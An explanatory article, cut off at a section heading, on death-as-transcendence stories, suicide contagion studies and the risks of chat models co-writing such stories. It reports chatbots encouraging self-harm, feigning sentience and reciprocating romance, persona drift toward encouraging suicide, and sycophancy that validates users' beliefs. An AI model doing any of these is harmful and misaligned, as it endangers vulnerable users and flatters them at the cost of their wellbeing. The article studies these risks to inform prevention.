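# AI-generated stories that present death as transcendence, and what models should refuse

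## Stories in which dying is an arrival, and what a chat model adds

Anyone who is in distress or thinking about suicide can talk to someone now. People in the United States can call or text 988, and people elsewhere can find crisis services on the website of the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP).

A transcendence narrative is a story or argument in which dying leads to a better state, place, union or identity. In its common forms, the dying person rejoins a dead parent or lover, returns home, escapes the body, rises to a higher level of being, or finds peace at last. Many works combine several of these. In the closing scene of Wagner's opera *Tristan und Isolde*, first staged in 1865, Isolde finds Tristan dead, sees him alive again as her surroundings fade, and dies singing music that Wagner titled "Transfiguration".

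Stories in which dying is an arrival are found in scripture, tragedy, elegy and hospice writing, where they comfort the bereaved and give dying people a way to talk about what is coming. Most people who read or hear them come to no harm. That judgement rests mainly on how many people live with these stories, because researchers have mostly studied news reports of suicide.

Suicide contagion, or the Werther effect, is a rise in suicidal acts after people encounter a suicide or an account of one. It is named after the hero of a Goethe novel who takes his own life. According to *Preventing suicide* (2023), the World Health Organization's guide for journalists, a number of suicides followed the book's publication and several European countries banned it. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal ideation (thinking about, considering or planning one's own suicide) or suicidal acts after people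 encounter stories of someone coping with a suicidal crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who considers suicide but changes his mind when others remind him of alternatives.

The kind of story seems to matter a good deal. The 2022 study *Is the narrative the message?* found that suicides rose over time after media reports with harmful narratives, fell after reports about coping, and did not change substantially after reports with neither. The reader also matters. WHO lists young people, people with mental health conditions or a history of suicidal behaviour, and people bereaved by suicide among the most vulnerable. It says the risk of imitation is highest when the reader resembles the person in the story.

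WHO also tells journalists not to romanticise suicide, that is, not to present it as beautiful, noble, peaceful or admirable. IASP (2026) also lists glamorising among the features of reporting that raise the risk of contagion. A transcendence narrative need not do this. A hymn about going home has nothing to do with suicide, and a hospice poem about release describes someone who is already dying of an illness. Transcendence narratives start to overlap with romanticised suicide when a character chooses to die and the story presents that choice as the way to reach transcendence.

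### What changes when a chat model writes the story

A published story is the same for every reader, including critics. The author has never met most of its readers, and one who finds an image of death consoling must work out alone how it relates to their own life.

A chat model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Gemini, writes for one person at a time. A widower might ask for a story in which a couple meet again after death. Within a few exchanges he has told the model his wife's name and described the garden she kept and the quarrel he regrets, and the model can put all of it into the story. If the ending doesn't move him, he can ask for another as often as he likes, and if he voices a doubt, the model can address it in the next reply.

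His request is ordinary, and the result may well comfort him. But the same steps can lead someone who is already considering suicide to a personalised rationale for dying, which is a reason to die built from their own life, beliefs or relationships. That reason may come from the model, since long chats of this sort are often a form of co-authoring, in which the user and the model write a text together over many turns and the model adds ideas, images and reasons of its own.

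A fictional frame, the shared understanding that a text is invented and about someone other than the user, ordinarily protects readers of dark fiction. That protection weakens when the main character has the user's name, losses and beliefs, because the story is then about the user, even if both parties still call it a story. WHO's point about resemblance applies directly, since such a character resembles the user about as closely as a character can. However, the studies behind WHO's advice dealt with newspapers, television and other mass media, so extending their findings to a private story is an inference.

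A chat model also adds a voice that the user may feel close to. A companion chatbot keeps up a personal relationship with the user, often in the role of a character, and general-purpose assistants can come to do the same. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Every participant expressed friendship or romantic feeling towards the chatbot. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. It is unclear from the logs whether affection prolonged the conversations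 or long conversations led to affection.

The same logs contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. These participants came forward because something had gone wrong, many of them through a support group, so the percentages can't be generalized to all chatbot use. The logs do show that chatbots have failed this way in real conversations with people who had come to treat them as friends or partners.

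### How a model comes to write this way

All of this can happen without any intent to harm. Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of human writing to estimate which word is likely to come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next word given all the words so far. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be parts of words.) The model draws one word from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In a chat, the text includes everything the user and the model have written so far.

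This gives models a strong tendency to continue a conversation in the way it began. If forty messages have treated death as a homecoming, a model is more likely to write another in the same style than to ask plainly whether the user is safe, unless later training has made that question more likely.

Roles work in a similar way. Before the user types anything, a hidden opening text describes the character the model should play. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the conversation then extends or overwrites that brief description, and a user can coax the model into a quite different role without meaning to, depending on the tone of the conversation and the characters in the training text. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of the love triangle, a plot so familiar that a suitable prompt will produce a rejected lover. Human writing also has many lovers who wait beyond death.

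That account concerned the raw model, before companies train it further. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends it to finished products. The paper argues that later training draws out and refines one character, the Assistant, and that a person who talks to an AI assistant is dealing with something like a character in a story the model generates. Anthropic, the AI company that published the paper, is confident that this is an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that the account is complete or that it will still hold as later training grows longer and more intensive.

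A chat model can drift away from its Assistant character during a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three openly available models to play 275 characters, recorded the models' internal activity, and found a direction in it that separates the default Assistant from figures such as ghosts, bards and prophets. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and most writing help, but moved away from it during therapy-like talk and philosophical talk about AI. Emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular voice were among the individual messages that caused drift. A grieving person who asks for a story in a dead parent's voice is likely to send both kinds of message.

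In the researchers' simulated case studies, one drifting model supported a user's growing isolation and another eventually encouraged suicidal ideation. But some of the alternative characters were harmless, and distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers (r between 0.39 and 0.52). Drift looks treatable. When Lu and colleagues kept the models' internal activity within the Assistant's usual range, harmful answers to role-play prompts designed to provoke them fell by nearly 60%, and the models did no worse on standard tests. These models are smaller and older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the mechanism is a better guide to current models than the exact rates are.

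Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, adds a separate pressure. It comes partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the chat model to write answers that the second model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to the preferences themselves. If people tend to favour answers that accept a question's premise, the second model learns to score agreement highly, and further training makes the chat model more agreeable, even when the premise is false. In a story about dying, the premise may be the user's own belief that death leads somewhere better.

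OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, for which the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. The new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and it began to withdraw the update three days after release. The small group of users who tried the new version before launch had seemed to like it. A user's approval of a reply is poor evidence that it is good for them, which matters a great deal when the user is revising a story about their own death until it feels right.

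Careful thinking may not fully protect a user from a chatbot that reinforces false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model in which a sycophantic chatbot leads even an ideally rational user into steadily firmer false beliefs. The result shows that this process is possible but doesn't establish how common it is.

Many chat services also keep notes on a user from one conversation to the next. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested how such memory affects sycophancy. They generated conversations in which a simulated user voices a misconception, fed them to three commercial memory systems, and then asked the model a related question. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's mistaken view. Given the full earlier conversation, OpenAI's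 GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of moral questions. Given memory notes instead, it switched on 18.1% to 41.2%, depending on the memory system. On science questions the effect was much smaller, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

The researchers attribute most of the problem to the note-taking, which stores short snippets of what the user said and drops the context that corrected it. In one of the systems, Mem0, the rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistaken moral view and 42.1% when it had criticised it. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had explicitly taken the mistake back. None of the questions concerned suicide, but the pattern carries over. Someone might tell a model one evening that dying would be a way home, get a sensible answer, and not reply. The next evening, the model could have a note of the belief but not of the answer.

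Evidence from real users is more mixed. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from 38 college students in the United States, then tested how several models gave personal advice. With a stored profile of the user, over-agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. OpenAI has also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, without evidence that it does so broadly. Memory seems to be a risk that varies by product and that design can reduce.

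These pressures build up slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article on chatbots and mental health, acknowledges that many of the benefits are real. It also describes a minority of users who move gradually towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely at a single tipping point. Families have sued chatbot companies over deaths that followed long conversations.

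### What a rule would have to separate

Anyone who sets rules for these models has to work out which features of transcendence narratives are dangerous, and how a rule can block the dangerous stories without also blocking fiction and discussion of religion and death.

How a model can recognize a dangerous story depends on what makes the story dangerous. If the danger lies in imagery of homecomings and reunions, a filter on the text could catch it, but the filter would also catch many hymns. If the danger lies in the fit between a story and its reader, the text alone will not reveal it, because the same paragraph can be harmless in a novelist's draft and dangerous in a chat with someone who spoke of suicide an hour earlier. A rule based on that fit has to consider the whole conversation, and perhaps earlier ones, which creates problems of privacy and error.

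Refusing the whole subject would be simpler, but it would lead to over-refusal, in which a model declines legitimate and safe requests, here from novelists, chaplains, mourners and people who are dying. It could also work against suicide prevention. WHO advises that talking openly about suicide can give a person other options, or time to reconsider. *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality*, a 2024 study, cites evidence that people vulnerable to suicidal thoughts benefit especially from stories of hope and recovery, and a model that avoids the topic cannot help anyone write one. The same story can also affect vulnerable people differently. *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, a 2020 paper on the television drama *13 Reasons Why*, reports that some vulnerable viewers became less suicidal after watching and others were worse off. A rule that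 judges only the text will therefore be wrong for some of these people, whether it allows the story or refuses it.

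## News reports of suicide: what contagion studies have measured

Until the 1970s, the evidence for suicide contagion consisted of anecdotes, many of them about Goethe's novel. In a 1974 study, the sociologist David Phillips compared the number of suicides in months with and without a front-page suicide story in an American newspaper. WHO reports that he found 33 months with such a story over a 20-year period, and that suicides rose in 26 of them. If a rise and a fall had been equally likely each month, 26 or more rises would occur by chance about once in 1,500 tries.

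More than 100 studies have followed. Two early ones, by Wasserman and by Stack, covered a longer period, used suicide rates instead of raw counts, and reached the same result. Other researchers found that suicides rose after national television news reports in the United States and after celebrity deaths in Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea. In Austria, Etzersdorfer, Voracek and Sonneck studied suicides after the country's largest newspaper covered a celebrity's suicide. They found a greater increase in the regions where the paper sold most, a pattern that a nationwide event such as a recession would not easily produce.

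*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 31 studies of news and other non-fiction. Its main results come from the 20 studies with the lower risk of bias. The results are given as a rate ratio, which is the suicide rate after the reports divided by the rate expected without them, so 1.13 means 13% more suicides than expected.

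| What the media reported | What the researchers counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
| A celebrity's suicide, including the method | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
| Suicide in general | All suicides, for each extra article | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day |

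The 13% is an average over very different cases. Suicides rose by 17% in the studies of entertainers and by 8% in those of other celebrities, some of whom were little-known regional politicians. Three of the 14 studies concerned the actor Robin Williams, and the average falls to 10% if only the best of the three is kept. Small studies that found no effect also seem to be missing from the literature, which would make the true figure lower still. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* points to a likely reason: researchers mostly picked their own cases, and may have picked deaths that seemed to have had an impact.

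In general reporting, an extra article about suicide had no measurable effect on the number of deaths. None of the pooled studies rated articles against reporting guidelines, so the researchers think harmful and helpful articles may have cancelled each other out. Because the studies lack those ratings, WHO goes a little beyond the data when it describes the 13% rise as following "sensationalist" coverage.

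### How researchers estimate deaths that would not have happened

Williams died by suicide in August 2014. Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018), in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, estimated that the United States had 1,841 more suicides than expected between then and the end of December. Nobody can observe the autumn that would have followed had Williams lived, so the estimate depends on a forecast. The researchers fitted a model to the monthly numbers from January 1999 to July 2014. Leaving out its statistical refinements, it works like this:

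forecast for month t = yₜ₋₁ + (yₜ₋₁₂ − yₜ₋₁₃) + a correction for recent forecasting errors

Here y is the number of suicides in a month. The forecast for August 2014 starts from the July figure, adds the change between July and August of the previous year, and adjusts for how far off the model has lately been. Later months build on the earlier forecasts. For the five months together the model predicted 16,849 suicides, and the country recorded 18,690. The excess is 10.9% of the forecast. (The paper's own figure of 9.85% is the excess as a share of recorded deaths.)

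The estimated excess depends on the forecasting method. Phillips estimated a normal month by averaging the same month in the years before and after. For August 2014, that method gives 3,746 expected suicides instead of the newer model's 3,586, which would cut the month's excess from 417 to 257. To check their model, Fink and colleagues used it to forecast the last five months of 2013, when no such death had occurred, and the forecast matched the recorded numbers well.

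Suicides stayed high throughout 2015, near the upper edge of the model's range, long after most of the coverage had ended, so something else may also have been raising the numbers. The researchers think it unlikely that another event caused the rise, because suicides began rising just as news reports about suicide peaked, but they did not include unemployment or other outside influences in the model.

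A study of this kind also cannot show that any of the people who died had read about Williams, because it compares only total coverage with total deaths. Every population study of contagion has this limitation. Carmichael and Whitley (2019) also note, in *Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States*, that Fink and colleagues had tentatively blamed sensational coverage without analysing its content.

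Totals are also of little use for judging individual risk. In a country of roughly 320 million people, 1,841 extra deaths are fewer than six per million. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a survey estimate that 9.4 million American adults had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. Even if every extra death had been in that group, about one in 5,000 of its members would have died. Some people were surely at far higher risk, but they can't be identified from population data. Studies of individuals are more useful for this, though they usually measure suicidal thoughts rather than deaths. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues report that such studies have found that media portrayals of suicide can worsen mood, self-esteem and suicidal thoughts, especially in people who have contemplated suicide before.

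### Which features of a report matter

The singer Kurt Cobain's death in 1994 had little effect on suicides in the Seattle area, where he lived. Fink and colleagues suggest that restrained reporting and steady messages about prevention may be the reason, but they note that the study counted deaths only in that area and that the national trend may have differed. To test such explanations, researchers code the features of many articles and check which features precede a rise in suicides.

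In Australia, Pirkis and colleagues found increases in suicide after repetitive stories that reported methods and reinforced popular misconceptions about suicide. In a case-control study of youth suicide clusters in the United States between 1988 and 1996, Gould and colleagues compared newspaper coverage of the first death in a cluster with coverage of similar deaths that no cluster followed. According to WHO's summary, stories about the first death in a cluster were more often on the front page or illustrated, named the method or used the word "suicide" in the headline, and gave more details about the person and the death. This design links coverage to particular communities more closely than national totals do, but it does not show who read the stories. CDC's *Background and Rationale* (2024), part of the US public health agency's guidance on clusters, describes their causes as "not well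 understood".

Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, coded 497 Austrian media items for features such as main focus, prominence and reported method, and compared them with later suicides. Suicides increased after items that dwelt on suicidal acts, death and hopelessness. After items about people who got through a crisis, suicides decreased in the areas where those items reached many readers, which was the first evidence for the Papageno effect.

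The evidence linking coverage to contagion is strongest for method detail. Content studies found this link, and general gloom would not easily explain the 30% rise in deaths by the reported method. The evidence for repetition and prominence is also direct, but less consistent. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 14,638 Austrian articles that linked high volumes of harmful coverage to higher suicide rates. But a Toronto study of 6,367 articles from 2011 to 2014 found slightly fewer deaths after weeks with more articles about suicide.

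There is also direct evidence on articles that repeat myths about suicide, especially the myth that a suicide was inevitable. In Toronto, the odds that suicides would rise in the following week were roughly twice as high after an article that made this claim. Only 44 articles made it, so the true effect could be close to nothing or much larger. Of the features tested, this one is the closest to a transcendence narrative, because many such narratives treat the death as fated.

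### Identification with the person who died

Contagion researchers use "identification" to mean a reader's sense of connection with the person in the story. *Is the narrative the message?* describes two forms, vertical (the reader looks up to the person) and horizontal (the person is of the same age, sex or circumstances as the reader). Imitation can occur without either form of identification.

The larger effects of entertainers' deaths are evidence for the vertical form. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a 2021 literature review, found that the deaths of famous villains and of the economic elite do not seem to prompt imitation. For the horizontal form, *Copycat effects after media reports on suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2009) used Austrian newspaper reports on 179 named people who had died by suicide to test whether later suicides were concentrated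 among people like them. WHO cites this study among its evidence that similarity strengthens imitation. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) found that South Koreans responded more strongly to the suicides of celebrities of their own gender.

The Williams data fit this pattern less well than Fink and colleagues suggest. They note that most of the excess deaths were among men, but men account for most suicides in any year. Suicides were about 11% above the forecast for men and 10% for women. Williams was 63, but the rise was about 21% among 12- to 19-year-olds and 9% among people over 60. If identification contributed to the rise, it probably depended more on admiration or familiarity than on likeness.

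### How little is known about romantic framing

WHO states that stories which glorify or glamorise a suicide are more likely to lead to imitation. Few studies isolate the effect of glamour, which usually appears alongside fame, heavy coverage and detail about the method, each separately associated with later deaths. The Toronto coders recorded glorified or romanticised suicide as a separate feature and found it in 47 of the 6,367 articles. Suicides rose after 16 of those 47, a slightly lower share than after the other articles. With so few cases, the result is compatible with a modest harmful effect, no effect or a protective effect.

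The study of whole narratives does not settle the matter either. *Is the narrative the message?* reused the Toronto articles and had to build its narrative types afterwards from the features already coded. It defined a "harmful narrative" as any report of a celebrity's suicide, or of another person's suicide if the report included the method. That definition covered 2,882 articles, from the most lurid to the most sober, regardless of what they suggested about the meaning of the death. The comparison group of protective narratives had 355 articles.

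There is even less evidence about the effects of afterlife framing. The Toronto list of potentially harmful features had no entry for reunion, homecoming or death as a better state. These studies fall well short of showing either that such imagery causes suicides by itself or that it is safe.

### What WHO advises, and the reasons it gives

WHO's 2023 guidance for journalists is partly a judgement about plausible harm. WHO advises them not to romanticise suicide because praising a death can encourage suicide. If the person was a celebrity, readers may conclude that society honours the act. WHO similarly objects to the phrase "successful suicide" because it implies that death is a desirable outcome.

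It also warns against presenting suicide as a viable solution to problems or a common reaction to them. The facts it lists for journalists explain why: suicidal people are often ambivalent about dying and want relief from pain, acute risk often passes, and many people who survive a near-fatal attempt are later glad they did. A report that presents death as the answer leaves out these other ways the crisis can end.

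WHO objects to reports that give a single cause for a suicide because a suicide always involves several factors. It also warns that if a report blames a death on a break-up, vulnerable readers who have just been through one may identify with the person who died. The Toronto articles don't support this warning, since those that gave a single cause were not followed by more suicides.

WHO advises against reporting the details of suicide notes, last messages and final posts, even when already public, because their writers had a different audience in mind. Quoting them can romanticise the death, lead vulnerable readers to identify with the person who died, and distress the family.

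It is uncertain whether such advice saves lives. In Vienna, one early set of guidelines addressed a particular type of suicide. After its introduction, suicides of that type fell by 75%, and all suicides in the city fell by 20%. Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, journalists were 33% more likely to leave out the method and 16% more likely to avoid a single explanation. Avoidance of sensational, romanticising or normalising language rose by 12%, but the confidence interval ran from a 2% fall to a 29% rise. Only three of the studies measured suicides, and together they showed a 3% fall that could easily be due to chance. The researchers could not tell how much effort went into promoting each set of guidelines, so the weak results may partly reflect weak promotion.

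### Stories of coping

There is less evidence for the Papageno effect, but it is better in one respect because it includes randomised trials. Researchers can ethically give people stories that may help them, so they can let chance decide who receives the story and who receives something else. WHO reports that eight trials after the 2010 study found protective effects. A 2022 meta-analysis of trials found a small but meaningful reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* identifies two limits of the early trials. They used suicidal ideation as their main outcome, and they recruited participants from the general population or online rather than from psychiatric care.

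Researchers still depend on population data to study deaths. The American rapper Logic released a song named after the telephone number of the national suicide prevention line. During the 34 days when the song attracted the most public attention, the line received 6.9% more calls than expected and the country had 245 fewer suicides than expected, a reduction of 5.5%. Like the Williams estimate, this one depends on a forecast and is open to the same doubts. The Toronto data are less encouraging. When researchers tested protective features one at a time, including messages of hope, none had a detectable link to suicides in the following week. The decline appeared only in the later analysis of articles that had a protective element and mentioned no suicidal act.

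That difference suggests that a helpline number or a hopeful last line may do little to offset a story about a death. The trials and the Austrian study tested stories in which someone considers suicide and finds a way to go on living.

### From a newspaper to a private chat

The main percentages from these studies describe what happens across a whole population after weeks of coverage of a real person's death. They cannot be converted into the risk that one invented story poses to one reader in a conversation with a chat model. Prominence has no counterpart in a chat, though repetition has a loose one when a user returns to the same story night after night. Newspaper studies count reports across a whole population, so they cannot show how that repetition affects one person.

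The advice most directly applicable to AI-generated stories is to avoid describing suicide methods, because a person can use that information equally well wherever they find it. Identification with the person who dies probably matters there too, although the Williams figures suggest that likeness alone may not drive imitation. The trials of coping stories resemble a chat more closely than the population studies do, because they gave each participant a text and measured that person's thoughts afterwards. They offer some experimental support for letting models help users write about surviving a crisis. For ethical reasons, no comparable trials exist of stories that make death attractive.

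Online message boards may be a closer comparison than newspapers because their users get replies. WHO calls the research on them very limited and finds signs of both benefit and harm. People at risk of suicide often report feeling less alienated when they use social media, and some report fewer suicidal thoughts, particularly on sites that offer constructive help and do not condone suicide. Case studies also describe boards where vulnerable people learned about methods and were encouraged toward suicide.

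A chat log records exactly what one person read, in what order, and what they wrote back, which no newspaper study has been able to do. But unlike population data, a log has no comparison group, so it cannot show what that person would have done without the chatbot.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also left fictional suicides out of their meta-analysis because including them would have made the studies harder to compare, and they draw no conclusions about fiction. The best-known attempts to measure the effects of a fictional suicide concern the television drama *13 Reasons Why*.

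## 13 Reasons Why: what a fictional suicide can do

Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why* on 31 March 2017. The drama, adapted from a 2007 novel, is about Hannah Baker, a 17-year-old who dies by suicide after classmates bully, assault and betray her. Before her death she records 13 tapes for the people she holds partly responsible, and each tape sets up one episode. Viewers posted more than 11 million tweets about the series within three weeks. Researchers who study suicide contagion had a rare chance to examine one fictional death that a very large young audience saw at about the same time.

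### A voice after death

The tapes let Hannah speak after her death. Her classmates have to listen and can't reply. They come to understand what they did to her, and some change or face consequences. The first season has no heaven or reunion, so it is at most a secular analogue of the transcendence narrative, but death still makes Hannah, whom nobody listened to, the narrator and judge of everyone who hurt her.

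This fantasy depends on viewers hearing Hannah's voice throughout, which makes her seem present when her classmates finally understand. In reality, a person who dies by suicide is not there to hear an apology and has no control over whether anyone offers one.

Suicide prevention experts objected to the graphic death scene because it showed a method, the detail most clearly linked to imitation in studies of news. They also objected to the plot. *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) reports critics' concern that the series presented suicide as a way to achieve something, such as revenge or change in a community. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) adds that the story made seeking help look futile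 and made the suicide seem to benefit others.

The creators included the scene because they believed that showing how painful suicide is would deter people. The plot is also defensible, because a story about the aftermath of a suicide can show a vulnerable viewer how much it hurts the people left behind.

### Two estimates of the deaths that followed

Two research teams used data from earlier months to forecast the number of youth suicides, then compared the forecast with the deaths recorded, much as Fink and colleagues did after Robin Williams's death. The teams were Bridge and colleagues and, in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States* (2019), Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues. Both expected a larger effect on girls because Hannah is a girl.

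| | Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2019) | Bridge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 10 to 19 | 10 to 17 |
| Data | 1999 to 2017 | 2013 to 2017 |
| Rise (95% confidence interval) | 13% over April to June (6% to 21%) | 29% in April (9% to 53%) |
| Boys | 12% (3% to 22%) | 35% (12% to 64%) |
| Girls | 22% (7% to 36%) | 15% (−11% to 50%) |
| Extra deaths | 94 in three months | 195 in nine months |

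Neither team found a clear rise in suicides among adults. Bridge and colleagues also checked homicides, which might have risen if young people's lives had worsened in general, and found no change.

The two estimates differ more than they first appear to. For April alone, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues estimated 38 extra deaths at ages 10 to 19, while the figures from Bridge and colleagues imply 58 at ages 10 to 17. A narrower age group can have more extra deaths only if deaths at 18 and 19 fell below expectation, so the forecasts probably account for much of the gap. The estimate of 38 is also very uncertain, with an interval of about 11 to 66.

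The published interval for the 195 deaths, 168 to 222, looks too narrow. It matches the interval for a simple count of 195, but 195 is the difference between a forecast and a total of roughly 1,350 deaths. Chance variation in that total would widen the interval to about 123 to 267, even if the forecast were perfect.

The pattern by sex is also unclear. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found a larger percentage rise among girls, but their confidence intervals for girls and boys overlap heavily. Bridge and colleagues found a clear rise only among boys. They point out that a boy in the series also attempts suicide, and that about 36 girls a month died by suicide before the release, which may have been too few for their study to detect an effect.

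Netflix replied that experts agree there is no single reason people take their own lives, according to AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019). The company also said that youth suicide had been rising for years and that two spikes among girls, in November 2016 and March 2017, came before the show.

### How the treatment of the trend changes the result

Suicide rates among American males aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017. Daniel Romer, research director of the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, considered this far too large an increase for one television series to explain. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020), he took up the question of how much of it would have happened anyway, given that rates were already rising.

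For their count of extra deaths, Bridge and colleagues used a forecasting method called Holt-Winters. In its simplest form, the forecast made h months ahead is:

forecast = L + h × b + s

Here L is the latest smoothed level of the suicide rate, b is its latest smoothed monthly change, and s is the usual seasonal departure for that month. Because b stays fixed once the forecast begins, the forecast is a straight line plus the seasonal departures.

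Romer instead fitted a curve to the boys' rates:

rate in month t = a + b × t + c × t² + remainder

The c term lets the rise speed up over time. Romer subtracted the curve, then removed the part of each month's remainder that could be predicted from the previous two months, and tested whether what was left in April 2017 was unusual.

An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a country records 100, 102 and 106 deaths in three successive years, then 112 in the fourth, when a show comes out. A straight line that continues the latest rise forecasts 110 for that year, so the show appears to have caused two deaths. A curve in which the yearly rise grows by two each time forecasts 112, so the show appears to have caused none.

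After removing the curve, Romer found no significant increase in boys' suicides over the three months after the release. The rate for April alone was still high by 0.173 deaths per 100,000 boys, which is 37% of the average monthly rate before the release and close to Bridge and colleagues' estimate for boys. But the rate was just as high in March, and the series came out only on the last day of that month. For girls, Romer found a smaller rise that occurred only in April and could have been due to chance.

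Romer's method also has a weakness, because it fits the curve to all 60 months from 2013 to 2017, including the nine after the release. If the series did raise suicides for the rest of 2017, the curve would have bent upwards to follow them, and Romer would have counted part of the effect as background. A straight-line forecast has the opposite fault, because any speeding up of an existing rise shows up as extra deaths.

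Replying in *Formal Comment*, Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) pointed out that their models included both trend and season, that Romer's left out season, and that Romer had reproduced their April result for boys. As for March, Netflix was already advertising the series to young people. Romer (2020) answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* that Bridge and colleagues' forecast allowed only a straight-line trend and that a trailer was unlikely to have as much effect as the show. Google searches about suicide did not rise noticeably until 6 April.

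Romer later obtained weekly figures for 2013 to 2018 and published his results in December 2022. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summary, *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings*, adolescent suicides usually rise in spring, and the apparent effect of the series disappears after adjustment for this and other factors. In 2020 Romer had seen no seasonal cycle in the monthly data. But season alone can't explain the disagreement, because both of the original studies had adjusted for it.

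The evidence that suicides rose in April is stronger than the evidence that the series caused the rise. The claim of 195 deaths over nine months has the weakest support. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that online interest in the series was negligible after June, yet Bridge and colleagues found significantly more suicides than forecast in months including December.

### Self-harm among girls

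Counting deaths may miss an effect on girls, who attempt suicide more often than boys but die less often. In *13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm among Teenage Girls*, Felton (2023) used a large national sample of American hospital records. Girls aged 10 to 19 made an estimated 10,460 emergency visits for self-harm in April 2017, which was 1,297 (14%) more than forecast (95% confidence interval 634 to 1,965). Typically, fewer than 1% of such visits end in death.

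The rise lasted two months, about as long as the online discussion. Visits for the form of self-harm shown in the series were unusually common in those months, and Felton found no comparable rise among boys or among adults aged 40 to 65. Felton accepts that the estimate is probably somewhat biased, since every forecasting model is imperfect. But a spring rise or a faulty trend would not easily explain why the increase appeared among girls, in those months and with that type of injury. This pattern is the best evidence that the series did harm, although the data do not show which of the girls had watched it.

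### Viewers who stopped and viewers who finished

Romer and other researchers surveyed Americans aged 18 to 29 before and shortly after the second season's release. People who started the season but stopped were especially likely to show an increase in suicidal risk. Those who watched all of it showed a decrease, and were more willing to help someone in distress than people who had stopped or never started.

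Viewers chose for themselves whether to stop watching, so the survey can't establish what caused the difference. Some may have stopped because they already felt worse. Or stopping may have made them feel worse, because they saw the painful part of the story and missed what came after it. A conversation with a chat model carries a similar risk, because the user can leave before a planned hopeful ending.

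Other surveys show how much the answer depends on who is asked. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues' 2019 paper summarises a survey of 21,062 people, most of them Brazilian, who had "liked" the series on Facebook. Among those who already had suicidal thoughts, 59.2% reported fewer after watching and 16.5% reported more. Researchers in an American emergency department questioned 87 suicidal young people, about half of whom had seen the series. Of those viewers, 51% believed it had increased their risk, and the risk was higher among those who identified with Hannah. The Facebook respondents were fans, who are likely to report that a series helped them, whereas the emergency department patients were in crisis.

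Netflix commissioned a survey from Northwestern University in which, according to AFP, a majority of teenagers said the series helped them understand depression and empathise with victims of bullying. The survey reported no outcomes related to suicide. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a 2023 review of 27 articles about the series, found both benefits, such as less stigma and more willingness to seek help, and harms, such as worse suicidal thoughts in vulnerable viewers.

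### Films in the laboratory

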